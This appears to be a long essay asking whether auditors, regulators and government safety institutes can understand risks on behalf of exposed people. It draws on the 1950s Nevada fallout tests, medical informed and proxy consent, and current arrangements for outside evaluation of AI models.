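# Can Independent Auditors, Regulators and Safety Institutes Understand a Risk on Behalf of the People Exposed to It?

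## Who is exposed, who holds the results, and who might look on their behalf

Informed consent is the authorisation a person freely gives after someone has told her what matters to a choice and she has understood it. Doctors seek it from patients before surgery, and researchers seek it from volunteers in drug trials. Writers on medical ethics commonly divide it into four elements. *Disclosure* means that the doctor explains the risks, the likely benefits and the alternatives. *Understanding* means that the patient grasps what she was told, which she may fail to do even after a perfect disclosure, for example if she signs the hospital form in a hurry. *Voluntariness* means that nobody forced or manipulated her. *Authorisation* means that she actively permits the operation rather than merely putting up with it.

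All this fits one doctor and one patient, but it fits badly when a single activity puts thousands or millions of people at risk, as a weapons test or a powerful AI system may. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, argued that such centralised decisions need a justification and that the consent of the people affected is the most promising one. He also thought that nobody can obtain consent from so many people, and he turned to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would accept.

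The number of people affected is one obstacle, and secrecy is another. Even if a risk affected only a single village whose residents had plenty of time to read, they would have nothing to understand if the evidence stayed confidential.

In this report, *exposed people* are those whom a risk could harm, even if they also benefit from the activity that creates it. A rancher downwind of a bomb test is exposed even if the bomb protects him from a foreign army. The *risk-imposer* is the body whose activity creates the risk and which holds the evidence about it. An *intermediary* is a separate body that sees confidential evidence and reports, judges or acts for people who cannot see it.

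### The Atomic Energy Commission and the people downwind

In a well-documented early case, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project in 1947, tested nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert and on Pacific atolls. In *Battlefield of the Cold War*, an official history by the AEC's successor agency, Fehner and Gosling (2006) count 120 Nevada tests between 1951 and 1958. AEC monitors measured the fallout, or radioactive dust, that came down beyond the site. AEC committees interpreted the measurements, and AEC officials told the public what they meant.

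Few people were in a position to contradict them. The AEC was then the main source of expertise on radiation effects, according to a history on the Department of Energy's website. Until 1975 it was also the federal agency chiefly responsible for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear power (Walker, 1997). The AEC set its own limits for its weapons tests and did not always want them publicized. In 1951 its Los Alamos laboratory asked for "official but unpublicized authority" to let test staff receive 3.9 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use), when the guideline from a private standards body was 3 roentgens in thirteen weeks.

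On 19 May 1953 the AEC set off a 32-kiloton device named Harry, and a slight change of wind carried heavy fallout over the area around St. George, Utah. According to Fehner and Gosling, a monitor in the town reported 0.3 roentgen an hour and, about four hours after the explosion, warned local officials that residents should take cover. By noon people were back on the streets. AEC safety staff estimated that the potential lifetime dose there was as high as 6 roentgens. The monitor also worried that cows were eating contaminated plants. He considered taking samples at the dairies but bought some milk in shops instead, to avoid alarming anyone. Scientists later estimated that some children in the area had received thyroid doses large enough to cause abnormalities, and others trivial doses.

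Some AEC officials were uneasy before Harry. Six days earlier, the director of the agency's biology division told the commissioners that a previous shot might have delivered ten roentgens in some thinly populated places. The same month, an internal committee reported that "good fortune" had helped keep fallout in nearby towns within the permitted limits.

Douglas Stringfellow, a congressman from Utah, complained that his constituents were frightened. AEC staff visited him in Washington and took him to Nevada to watch a later explosion. Two weeks after that, he wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had reassured people at home, in speeches and on the radio, that the fallout was too weak to harm them. Stringfellow came close to being an intermediary, because he represented exposed people, went to see for himself and reported back. But he saw a bomb explode, and Fehner and Gosling don't mention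 anyone showing him a dose estimate.

The same spring, several thousand of the roughly 10,000 ewes and lambs that had wintered near the test site died. On 10 June an AEC scientist told the commissioners that some of the animals had radiation burns in their nostrils and on their backs. A week later the biology director reported that, in the investigators' opinion, radiation had not caused the deaths but could have contributed to them. A Los Alamos veterinarian advising the AEC said it had "contributed to great losses". Laboratory evidence that autumn was mixed. Thyroid tissue from the sheep showed no sign of radiation damage, but at a meeting in October some scientists doubted that the experiments on skin lesions explained much about what had happened in Utah. In January 1954 the AEC published a report which concluded that radiation could not account for the lesions or the abnormal losses,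 and which did not mention any dissent. Two other federal bodies, the Public Health Service and the Bureau of Animal Industry, concurred, but the State of Utah, which answered to the ranchers, did not.

Whether fallout killed the sheep remained in dispute for decades. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* recounts the evidence of the scientist Harold Knapp, who told a House subcommittee that 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs had died and that fallout was the primary cause, contrary to the view of the National Research Council. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce published the subcommittee's report as *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980). In 1982, a federal judge who had rejected the ranchers' claims in 1956 reopened the case because he found that the government had defrauded his court by withholding information. An appeal panel overruled him a year later. Whatever killed the sheep,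 officials did not tell the public everything they knew. The AEC's own advisers disagreed in June, but the public heard only one side of that disagreement in January.

Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, offered a subtler reassurance. On 15 April 1955, according to the newspaper report *Dangers from Tests*, he said that fallout from the Nevada tests had "barely added" to the natural radiation present everywhere. This may well have been true as a national average, but a national average was not much use to a family living where the dust fell. The AEC's staff had estimated 6 roentgens for St. George, which is about sixty years' worth of natural radiation at the usual round figure of a tenth of a roentgen a year.

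### Reasons for keeping results confidential

This does not mean that the AEC should have published everything it had. People withhold evidence about risk for several reasons, and some justify much more secrecy than others.

The most persuasive reason for withholding results is that publication would help an attacker. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, gives this as one reason for not releasing all its safety work. If testers find a sequence of questions that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, publishing the sequence would increase the danger to the people who want to know about it, so they have their own reason to want it withheld. They have no such reason to want the testers to withhold the fact that they found something, or how serious it was.

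State security overlaps with this and can also justify withholding results. The Bravo test in the Pacific in March 1954 had more than twice the predicted yield. At a briefing that May, an AEC official laid its fallout pattern over a map of the north-eastern United States. With Washington as the target, people in New York without shelter would have received more than 500 roentgens, enough to kill half of them. The AEC classified the map as secret. A government in an arms race has some reason not to reveal how its newest weapon performs. But in February 1955 Strauss (1955) put out a public report with a section on the test's fallout pattern, so any justification for secrecy in May 1954 did not last long. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which went through the government's files in the 1990s, considered this a common failing. It accepted that some of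 the secrecy had merit, but complained that officials gave too little thought to when the need for it would end and often kept too few records for people to learn afterwards what had happened to them.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information. Anthropic also calls some of its information commercially sensitive, such as details of the computing power it uses and how it trains its models. The company has a real interest in protecting these details, but a person who bears the risk and owns no shares could fairly ask why that interest should outweigh hers. Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited a person familiar with such dealings who said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks, which leads to disputes and to cuts in what evaluators publish.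 Commercial value seems at most to justify keeping a fact from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not obviously from an outsider who has agreed to keep it confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already give financial auditors and prospective buyers access to confidential information on such terms.

The AEC often kept information secret to avoid embarrassment, which does not justify secrecy. During the war, doctors working for the bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium. The AEC decided in 1947 to keep this secret, and the Department of Energy's *The AEC's Reaction* attributes the decision to worries about public relations and lawsuits more than to national security. ACHRE found that in the same year an AEC medical board invoked a requirement of "informed consent" in a document that was itself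 secret. Sometimes officials gave a reason that sounded more respectable: they worried that the public would misunderstand the facts and overreact, or would understand them and stop supporting the programme. ACHRE answered that this reasoning can keep the public from discussing the matters that most affect everyone and would gain most from discussion. This is hard to dispute, because a fact that would lead people to withdraw their support matters to their choice, and disclosure is supposed to cover whatever matters to that choice.

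In practice the reasons for secrecy are mixed, and the risk-imposer decides which one to give. AEC officials said publicly that secrecy should go no further than national security required, but among themselves they cited public relations and legal liability. When ACHRE investigated the secret collection of human tissue for fallout studies, it found written evidence of the public-relations motive but had trouble finding a security motive, and surviving participants could not easily reconstruct one. Outsiders cannot tell whether a file was closed for a good reason or a bad one. Someone has to read it to find out, and that alone is a reason to want an intermediary, apart from any question of consent.

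### Three kinds of intermediary

The candidates are, roughly, private auditors, regulators and government safety institutes. AI is a convenient field for comparing them because all three are being developed there at the same time.

A private auditor works by agreement with the company under review. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to verify AI developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information, and to publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They acknowledge that access now usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can do much to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. One reviewer, METR, is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models and now has staff embedded at Anthropic. METR takes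 no money for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Brundage and colleagues treat payment by the audited company as common enough to need alternatives. An auditor can criticise the company or refuse to endorse its claims, but it cannot order the company to do anything.

A regulator gets its position from a statute. The legislature or the government appoints it, taxpayers or a levy on the industry pay for it, and it can demand evidence and impose changes only as far as the law allows. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads as giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including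 the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop.

A government safety institute is a public body with technical staff and no authority over the companies it studies. The best-known is the UK AI Security Institute, which dates from November 2023. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on developers' goodwill. Companies do have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, says the American and British institutes' national-security expertise helps it improve its own defences. But companies can withdraw their goodwill, or a third party can interfere. The Indian Express,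 in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, noted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was finished. The minister responsible said in October that testing of the latest models was under way, and added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

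| | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Usually the company under review | Often that company; sometimes donors | What the contract allows | Nothing |
| Regulator | Legislature or government | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | What the statute lets it demand | Changes, penalties or a halt, if the statute provides for them |
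| Government safety institute | Government | Taxpayers | What companies agree to share | Nothing |

The AEC would have scored well in the two right-hand columns because it saw all the fallout data and could have called off any test. But it also imposed the risk, so it was not an intermediary. The people of St. George had nobody who both knew the figures and worked for them.

An intermediary of the right kind might have changed that, but would not have given the town everything that informed consent requires. The residents could not decline the cloud and nobody asked them to authorise it, and a well-briefed outsider would not have changed either fact. Such a person could, however, have understood what the measurements meant, which the residents could not. The narrower question is whether the understanding of an intermediary who has seen the results can count in place of the exposed people's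 own when there is a good reason not to show them those results.

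## What understanding does in consent, and what another person can supply

Whether someone else's understanding can replace a person's own depends on what purpose her own serves in consent. Writers disagree about this, and *Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* reports that there is no canonical account of the goals of informed consent. Neal Dickert and colleagues count seven functions, according to *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records*, while *Money matters*, an article on "informed financial consent", lists three. Some items on the longer list, such as satisfying regulations, have little to do with understanding. Four functions do depend on it, and all four matter when a risk falls on a whole town.

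A person who understands a risk can weigh it by her own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. His doctors know far better than he does what will happen to his body, and they may all agree that he should accept. But they can't tell from their training how much his faith should count against his health.

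Understanding also protects people. The encyclopedia calls this the simplest reason for requiring consent: consent shields research volunteers from investigators who care too much about science or their own careers, and patients from careless or overconfident doctors. If the monitor in St. George had told parents he was worried about the cows, they could have stopped giving their children fresh milk for a while. But of the four functions, protection is probably the easiest for experts to take over, since they are often better at foreseeing harm.

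Understanding also makes the decision the person's own. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) point out in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that someone who authorises an operation permits the surgeon to proceed and takes on at least some responsibility for the outcome. They hold that she must understand she is doing both.

Finally, a person who knows what a risk-imposer told her can hold it to account if what happens is different. This seems to be part of the purpose of disclosure, even when disclosure does little to help people understand the risk. The encyclopedia gives the example of a long consent form that becomes harder to follow because it lists every serious risk. If leaving out some of those risks still seems wrong, transparency and accountability may explain why.

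Few patients are perfectly informed, so it would be unfair to compare an intermediary with one who is. *Supporting high-quality enrollment decision-making in clinical research* reports that consent procedures often fail to convey key information, partly because the forms are too complex. Many volunteers in drug trials also overestimate how much they will benefit, or don't understand that they may receive a placebo. An intermediary may therefore have to replace only an incomplete understanding.

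### Two neighbours and a verified number

Suppose an independent inspector reads a chemical plant's confidential records and confirms that a leak has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing Joan each year, and the same chance of killing Peter next door. Joan works at the plant and earns $2,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, while Peter gets nothing from it.

The inspector has answered several questions for Joan and Peter, and they have no reason to disagree about the answers. Each has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of dying from a leak over thirty years if the risk stays constant. If 10,000 people live with the same risk, the plant will kill about one of them a year on average. If the owners had been claiming a risk of one in a million, Joan and Peter now know that the owners misled them.

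Whether the risk is worth taking is another matter. Someone who considers only her own gains and losses will accept it, roughly, if

*b* > *p* × *L*

where *b* is her yearly benefit, *p* is the yearly probability of death, and *L* is how bad she considers her death, expressed in dollars at the rate she would use for small risks. Joan's benefit is $2,000 and *p* is 1/10,000, so she will accept if her *L* is below $20 million. The inspector supplied *p*, but only Joan can supply *L*, and a colleague with small children might reasonably put it higher. Peter's *b* is zero, so he will refuse whatever his *L* is, unless he cares about what the plant does for other people.

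Verification therefore matters more to Joan's decision than to Peter's. If the true risk were 1 in 500, Joan would accept only if her *L* were below $1 million, and she would probably look for another job. Peter would refuse whether the risk were 1 in 500, 1 in 10,000 or one in a million. He can still use the figure to decide whether to move away, or how hard to fight the plant.

He can also use it to bargain. Endörfer argues that a duty to compensate people for harm will probably be an important part of any compromise over risky activities that greatly benefit society. A yearly payment would put Peter in Joan's position, whereas compensation paid only after a fatal leak would go to his heirs. How large the yearly payment must be again depends on his *L*.

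The verified number also leaves out much that Joan and Peter might care about, such as whether the leak kills quickly or through cancer twenty years later, and whether it harms children more. According to a National Academies text on risk communication, people may disagree more about what risk is than about how large it is.

*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) similarly separates estimating a risk from judging whether it is worth taking. Asveld regards the judgement as basically a moral matter, on which laypeople have valuable expertise. But she thinks estimation isn't purely technical either, because assessors fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, some of them moral or economic, and different assumptions give different estimates. The inspector's 1 in 10,000 might assume that tired operators still follow the manual. If the inspector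 doesn't tell Joan and Peter about such assumptions, she makes part of their judgement for them without their noticing.

### Informing, verifying, guarding and consenting

The inspector verified a claim. An intermediary might also inform people, protect them, or consent for them, and which of these it is doing matters a great deal.

Informing means telling exposed people in plain language what the evidence shows. They still weigh the risk themselves, but secrecy limits how much the intermediary can tell them. Verifying means checking whether the risk-imposer's statements are true and reporting the result, often without revealing the evidence. Verification gives people a reliable figure to start from and makes the risk-imposer answerable for false ones.

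Guarding means keeping the risk down, by ordering changes or stopping the activity. A guard may well protect people better than they could protect themselves. In research on anonymised health records, the main danger is a breach of data security, which few patients can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these patients need legal and technical safeguards, along with a democratic decision about any remaining risk. But it also considers doctors under such close monitoring that they could not mistreat anyone with impunity. Most people think these doctors must still ask before they operate, so even excellent guarding doesn't do everything that consent does.

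An intermediary that consents to a risk claims to agree on behalf of the people exposed to it, which is a much larger claim than saying that a figure is correct. Its consent may also leave them worse off than having no representative, because on Faden and Beauchamp's account, whoever authorises an activity takes on some responsibility for what follows. If an intermediary had consented for St. George in 1953, the AEC could have answered later complaints by saying that the town had agreed.

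| What the intermediary does | Weighing by one's own values | Protection from harm | Making the decision one's own | Holding the risk-imposer to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts and leaves the weighing to the person | Helps if she can act on the facts | Helps if she can still refuse | Gives her grounds for complaint |
| Verifies | Makes the facts reliable | Discourages false reassurance | Does nothing alone | Exposes false statements |
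| Guards | Applies the guard's values | Reduces the risk directly | Does nothing | Helps if the guard publishes its reasons |
| Consents | Works only if it knows her values | Helps only if it is willing to refuse | Works only if she gave it the authority | May weaken her complaint |

### The stand-in argument

Someone who thinks that an intermediary can solve the problem of secret evidence might argue as follows.

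1. Consent to a risk requires that the exposed person, or someone who properly acts for her, understands the relevant facts.
2. The intermediary properly acts for the exposed people.
3. The intermediary is independent of the risk-imposer.
4. The intermediary can find out the relevant facts.
5. The intermediary can tell the exposed people what it finds, or act on it.

Therefore, the intermediary's understanding can stand in for theirs.

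The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to publish instructions for a weapon, or a million people to read a technical file. Its conclusion is also fairly modest, since it concerns only understanding, not the power to refuse.

Premise 1 is about consent itself, so if it is false, the argument fails no matter how institutions are reformed. Premises 2 to 5 are about particular institutions, and a badly designed institution could meet them after reform.

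### Whose understanding consent requires

Faden and Beauchamp offer two cases that seem to support premise 1. In the first, a physician undergoes a procedure she already knows well. She can give informed consent although nobody discloses anything to her, so it doesn't matter how she got the knowledge. But this doesn't show that someone else could have the knowledge instead of her. The second case comes closer to showing that. A patient who doesn't understand her tumour authorises her doctor, who does, to make all the decisions about her treatment. Faden and Beauchamp consider this unusual, but they count it as informed consent.

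But the patient does know that she is ill, that she is handing over the decisions, and that this doctor will make them. Suppose a second doctor has read the same scans and understood them just as well. His understanding adds nothing to her consent, because she did not put him in charge. Another person's understanding counts when the patient has knowingly chosen to rely on it, and she needs some understanding of her own to make that choice. This requirement is hidden in the words "properly acts for her" in premise 1.

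*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* reaches a related conclusion by asking what successful communication requires. It argues that the person who gives consent and the person who receives it must share an understanding of how it changes what they owe each other. Peter might not need to know any chemistry for that, but he and the plant's owners would need to agree about what he had permitted, and the inspector cannot understand this for him.

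According to the encyclopedia, bioethicists usually dislike letting a patient authorize her doctor to do whatever the doctor thinks best, but an arrangement she can cancel is easier to accept. She might say, for example, that the doctor should decide until she asks for the details. By the same reasoning, an intermediary would be harder to defend if the people at risk could never question or dismiss it.

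Other philosophers think that premise 1 demands too much understanding from everybody. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded talk from the University of Oxford, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that a volunteer can give valid consent without understanding the standard disclosure. One defence of this view is that an investigator who gives volunteers a fair opportunity to understand has done his part, even if some of them don't listen. This may be right, but it does little to help a risk-imposer whose evidence is secret, because a person has no opportunity to understand a file she isn't allowed to open.

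Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, ask what consent is for, and treat it as an act of communication by which a person waives a right or releases someone from an obligation. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, drawing partly on their book, compares consent to switching a protection off and on again in a precisely limited way. A patient who agrees to an injection in her arm switches off the usual rule against sticking needles into her, but only for that needle and that purpose. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better.

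If so, disclosure need not be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Manson and O'Neill think disclosure should aim at comprehension through effective communication, and that they value consent requirements as a defence against deceit, coercion and other abuse. It also draws on their book for the argument that deterring abuse and restoring trust do not require doctors to disclose every risk, or patients to understand every risk. On this argument, patients only need to be able to get the information easily if they suspect abuse.

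The stand-in argument is probably strongest here. Most patients will never ask for their file, but the doctor behaves well partly because they could. If the file must stay secret, an intermediary could read it on their behalf, and a dishonest doctor might fear a trained reader more than an untrained one. But the access Manson and O'Neill have in mind begins when the patient herself suspects something. The Utah ranchers, whose sheep had died, had good reason to be suspicious. An intermediary that inspected on its own timetable and took no complaints would not have let them follow up that suspicion, as a patient can by asking for her records.

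Disclosure must also have a purpose beyond deterring abuse. Suppose an honest doctor gives an excellent explanation that has worked with similar patients, then discovers that this patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. Most people would still expect the doctor to try again, as the encyclopedia notes, which suggests that the patient's own understanding matters even when nobody is deceiving her.

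### Consent outside the clinic

These arguments are about patients, and it isn't obvious that they carry over to people who live near a plant or downwind of a bomb. Critics of extending informed consent to engineering and business give several reasons for doubt. Nobody can draw up a precise list of the people an engineering project will affect, whereas a surgeon knows who the patient is. If everyone affected could veto a project, as a patient can veto her own operation, projects would hardly ever go ahead. And asking people to consent to a finished proposal leaves them out of the earlier discussion in which someone chose it over the alternatives.

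The difficulty about vetoes is general. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines the objection that if everyone had a right not to have risks imposed on them, that right would forbid all ordinary activities. It considers two possible replies, that the right applies only to risks above some threshold or that other considerations can outweigh it.

An intermediary could help here by replacing ten thousand separate vetoes, which are unworkable, with a single body that has the power to refuse. It can't do much about the difficulty of listing the affected people in advance. In May 1953, for example, a change of wind helped decide who was exposed. An intermediary could also worsen the problem with finished proposals if its job is to certify a plan that the risk-imposer has already chosen.

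Asveld thinks this trouble is more serious for technology than for medicine. Patients seldom dispute that curing disease is worthwhile, so they can usually leave the aim of treatment out of the discussion, but people do dispute the aims of technology. She quotes opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts who complained that the existing network was enough for messages and that the new masts served only luxury. A flawless audit of the masts' radiation would not have answered them. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to treatment, one that gives each individual less decisive authority. An intermediary could fit into such a procedure if it were free to ask about alternatives. In Nevada, it might have asked whether the AEC could wait for steadier winds or test somewhere else.

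MacLean thought in 1982 that nobody could obtain actual consent from so many people, so he proposed three models of consent to replace it. Each could justify more centralised decisions than the one before, but was also more controversial. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, MacLean (1986) called them models of indirect consent. He raised them in connection with regulatory agencies, which have to decide how much risk is acceptable and need some way of appealing to the consent of the governed. The trade-off is hard to avoid, because a form of consent that asks less of the people affected can cover more decisions but is easier for them to deny having given.

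One version relies on what a reasonable person would agree to. An intermediary could then report that any reasonable person who had seen the secret evidence would accept the risk. But Joan and Peter are both reasonable and give opposite answers, so the intermediary would have to specify whether the reasonable person works at the plant. Some political philosophers rest the state's authority on the presumed or hypothetical consent of its citizens, and Manson calls such theories "notoriously problematic".

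MacLean's *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2006) gives government a role that is easier to defend. He writes that when unequal power or a new technology makes consent less effective, democratic governments introduce regulations to reinforce the conditions of consent or establish procedures for obtaining it. On this view, the inspector enables Joan to decide sensibly about her job instead of deciding for her. This role suits an intermediary that informs or verifies much better than one that consents on someone's behalf.

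Traffic risks don't seem to require individual consent. Governments change traffic rules in ways that affect accident rates on a large scale, and few people think each citizen must agree first. But citizens can usually look up the accident figures and vote against the government that changed the rules, which they couldn't do if the figures were secret. So even someone who thinks public risks need no individual consent has a reason to want an intermediary, though mainly to hold whoever imposes the risk to account.

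### Knowing who checked

A more practical defence of premise 1 is that exposed people may not need to understand the evidence, so long as they understand who checked it, what that person checked and what remains unknown. An airline passenger who knows nothing about metal fatigue boards the plane because she believes that competent people inspect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arnon Keren and Ori Lev have similarly argued that a patient's consent can be valid despite poor comprehension, provided that she knows her comprehension is poor and withholds judgement accordingly.

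This defence is a good one, but the phrase "what remains unknown" covers two different situations. Volunteers can give informed consent to trying a drug so new that nobody has discovered its side effects, because the investigators know no more than they do, but they can't if the investigators know the side effects and keep quiet. An intermediary should therefore tell exposed people whether nobody has measured something or the risk-imposer has measured it and won't allow publication.

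It should also list what it did not check. People cannot easily tell what is missing from the evidence they receive, according to the National Academies text. A resident who reads that an inspector examined the plant's valves, alarms and staff training is unlikely to notice that the list leaves out the storage tanks.

People can be told everything about how a risk was checked without learning what the harm would be. If a competent outsider had told the parents of St. George that he had reviewed the fallout measurements, that the doses were within the permitted limits and that he was unsure about the milk, they still would not have known that the milk mattered because of the danger to their children's thyroids. A childless neighbour might not have cared about that, but for a parent it could easily have been the most important fact.

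How much an intermediary must pass on depends on which facts count as relevant, and medical law has three standards for deciding that. Depending on the standard, doctors must disclose what their profession usually discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own values. An intermediary that reports to thousands of strangers can't apply the third, but it could describe the kind of harm, who would suffer it and roughly how likely it is, and let people apply their own values. It can often do this without giving away the secret. A foreign government would have learned very little about how to build the bomb from an estimate of the dose to children in one town.

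Premise 1 therefore holds for the technical evidence behind an estimate, such as the instrument readings or the plant's maintenance records, but not for the kind and likelihood of the harm or the fact that people are relying on somebody else. The exposed people have to understand those things themselves.

They also need to have chosen to rely on that person, which is harder to arrange. The patient who left everything to her doctor had picked him, or at least accepted him, but Peter never authorised the inspector. Others may decide for some people without being chosen by them. Gerald Dworkin's chapter *Consent, representation, and proxy consent* (1988) discusses young children and the unconscious, who cannot make important decisions. Peter is a competent adult and could make this decision if the plant let him see its records, so it is doubtful that the rules for those people cover him.

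## Proxy consent in medicine and research

When a patient can't consent, someone else may consent for her, which ethicists call *proxy consent*. Medicine has used proxy consent for decades, so medical practice is a natural place to look for support for premise 2 of the stand-in argument, that the intermediary properly acts for the exposed people.

Gerald Dworkin's *Consent, representation, and proxy consent* separates the question of who should have the authority to decide from the question of what criteria should guide that person. Someone can have the authority without being able to apply the criteria, or the reverse. A man might know exactly what his girlfriend would say about a ventilator but have no legal standing, while her court-appointed guardian has never heard her speak.

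### Authority and criteria

A proxy's authority is clearest when the patient grants it herself. While she is competent, she can sign a document, such as a lasting power of attorney under Britain's Mental Capacity Act 2005, naming the person who will decide for her later. She can choose someone who shares her outlook, tell him what she wants, and revoke the document if they quarrel. If she names nobody, most American states direct doctors to her relatives in a fixed order.

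Proxy consent to research is more contentious than proxy consent to treatment, because research may do the patient no good. The judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg required the subject's own consent. *Proxy Consent to Research* (Saks, Dunn and colleagues, 2008) points out that this would rule out proxies altogether. Later codes relaxed the requirement. US federal regulations let an "individual or judicial or other body authorized under applicable law" consent for an adult who lacks capacity, so in principle even a committee could consent.

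The regulations leave it to the states to decide who may consent on another person's behalf, but many states had not made their position clear. Saks and colleagues found the term "legally authorized representative" about 295 times in state statutes. Of those uses, 180 referred to people inspecting the accounts of public agencies, and only 29 concerned medical treatment or research. In 2002, concern about this gap led the University of California, Los Angeles, to stop approving research on people with impaired judgement unless a court-appointed conservator had consented. California passed a law allowing relatives to consent, which took effect in January 2003.

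A proxy with authority still needs a criterion for deciding. Under *substituted judgment*, the proxy makes the choice the patient would have made if able. Under *best interests*, the proxy chooses what would be best for the patient. The two can conflict. If the Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood arrives at the hospital unconscious, a proxy using substituted judgment will refuse the transfusion, while a proxy who takes a purely medical view of the patient's interests will accept it. Of the two criteria, substituted judgment is the one meant to preserve the patient's own weighing of the risk, and it depends on the proxy knowing what the patient would have said.

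### How often proxies predict correctly

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz and colleagues systematically reviewed 16 studies of whether proxies, also called surrogates, know what patients would want. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to people who could still answer for themselves, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked their proxies to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

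The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and 19,526 pairs of answers. The proxies were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. Earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't help either, although results vary between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, lists a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions, and another of 60 pairs in which proxies did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. The review's overall figure is still similar, at a median agreement of 71%.

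If relatives do this badly, a committee of strangers might seem hopeless, but strangers can do surprisingly well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built a crude rule from opinion surveys of the American public. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that she would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise would not. The rule used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, it was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies were right 78.4% of the time. (Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

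So an inspector who has never met Joan or Peter may not be at much of a disadvantage, provided she has a good survey of what people like them want. But she faces a difficulty that a doctor doesn't. A doctor can give one patient a ventilator and withhold it from the next, while a chemical plant either runs or doesn't. Suppose a share *s* of the exposed people would accept the risk and the rest would refuse. A single decision for everyone can match the wishes of at most

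max(*s*, 1 − *s*)

of them. If 75% of a million people would accept, an intermediary that knew everybody's mind perfectly and approved the plant would still override 250,000 people. Better prediction wouldn't help them.

Proxies also differ from patients in how they feel about risk. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some apparent mistakes come from this difference rather than from misjudging what a partner wants. Others come from proxies who aren't trying to predict the patient's choice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced proxies said they wouldn't use an algorithm to predict patients' preferences because they had decided by the patient's best interests. A technical inspector could easily decide that way too, or let her own attitude to risk affect her judgment. She has probably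 spent her career around dangerous machinery and may be more comfortable with it than the neighbours are.

Wrigley (2007) argues in *Proxy consent* that proxies lack the moral authority people credit them with. He cites evidence that they predict patients' wishes poorly, and draws on philosophical theories of how we represent other minds to argue that accurate prediction is unlikely ever to be possible. He also objects that even a proxy who predicted perfectly would not have the final say under the Mental Capacity Act, because a professional judgement of the patient's best interests governs the decision. The person holding the power of attorney is in effect an adviser to the medical team, and Wrigley would prefer to admit this openly.

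He is less convincing about proxies whom patients choose themselves. A patient may want her sister to decide because of their relationship, even though she knows her sister will sometimes guess wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether patients care more about who decides or what is decided. But an intermediary that nobody chose can't justify its role by pointing to the patient's choice, so it has to rely on the quality of its judgement. Wrigley's adviser seems a better model for it than a proxy with authority to consent.

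### A competent adult who hands over the choice

A competent adult like Joan doesn't need a proxy, but she can choose to give up part of a decision. She can *waive* information and decide without hearing it. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a patient may do this, and compared it to ignoring the leaflet in a packet of medicine. She can also *delegate* the choice to somebody else, as the patient with the tumour did in Faden and Beauchamp's example.

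Waiver fits secret evidence poorly, because Joan can't turn down maintenance records that nobody has offered her. If she keeps working without them, she is only putting up with the secrecy.

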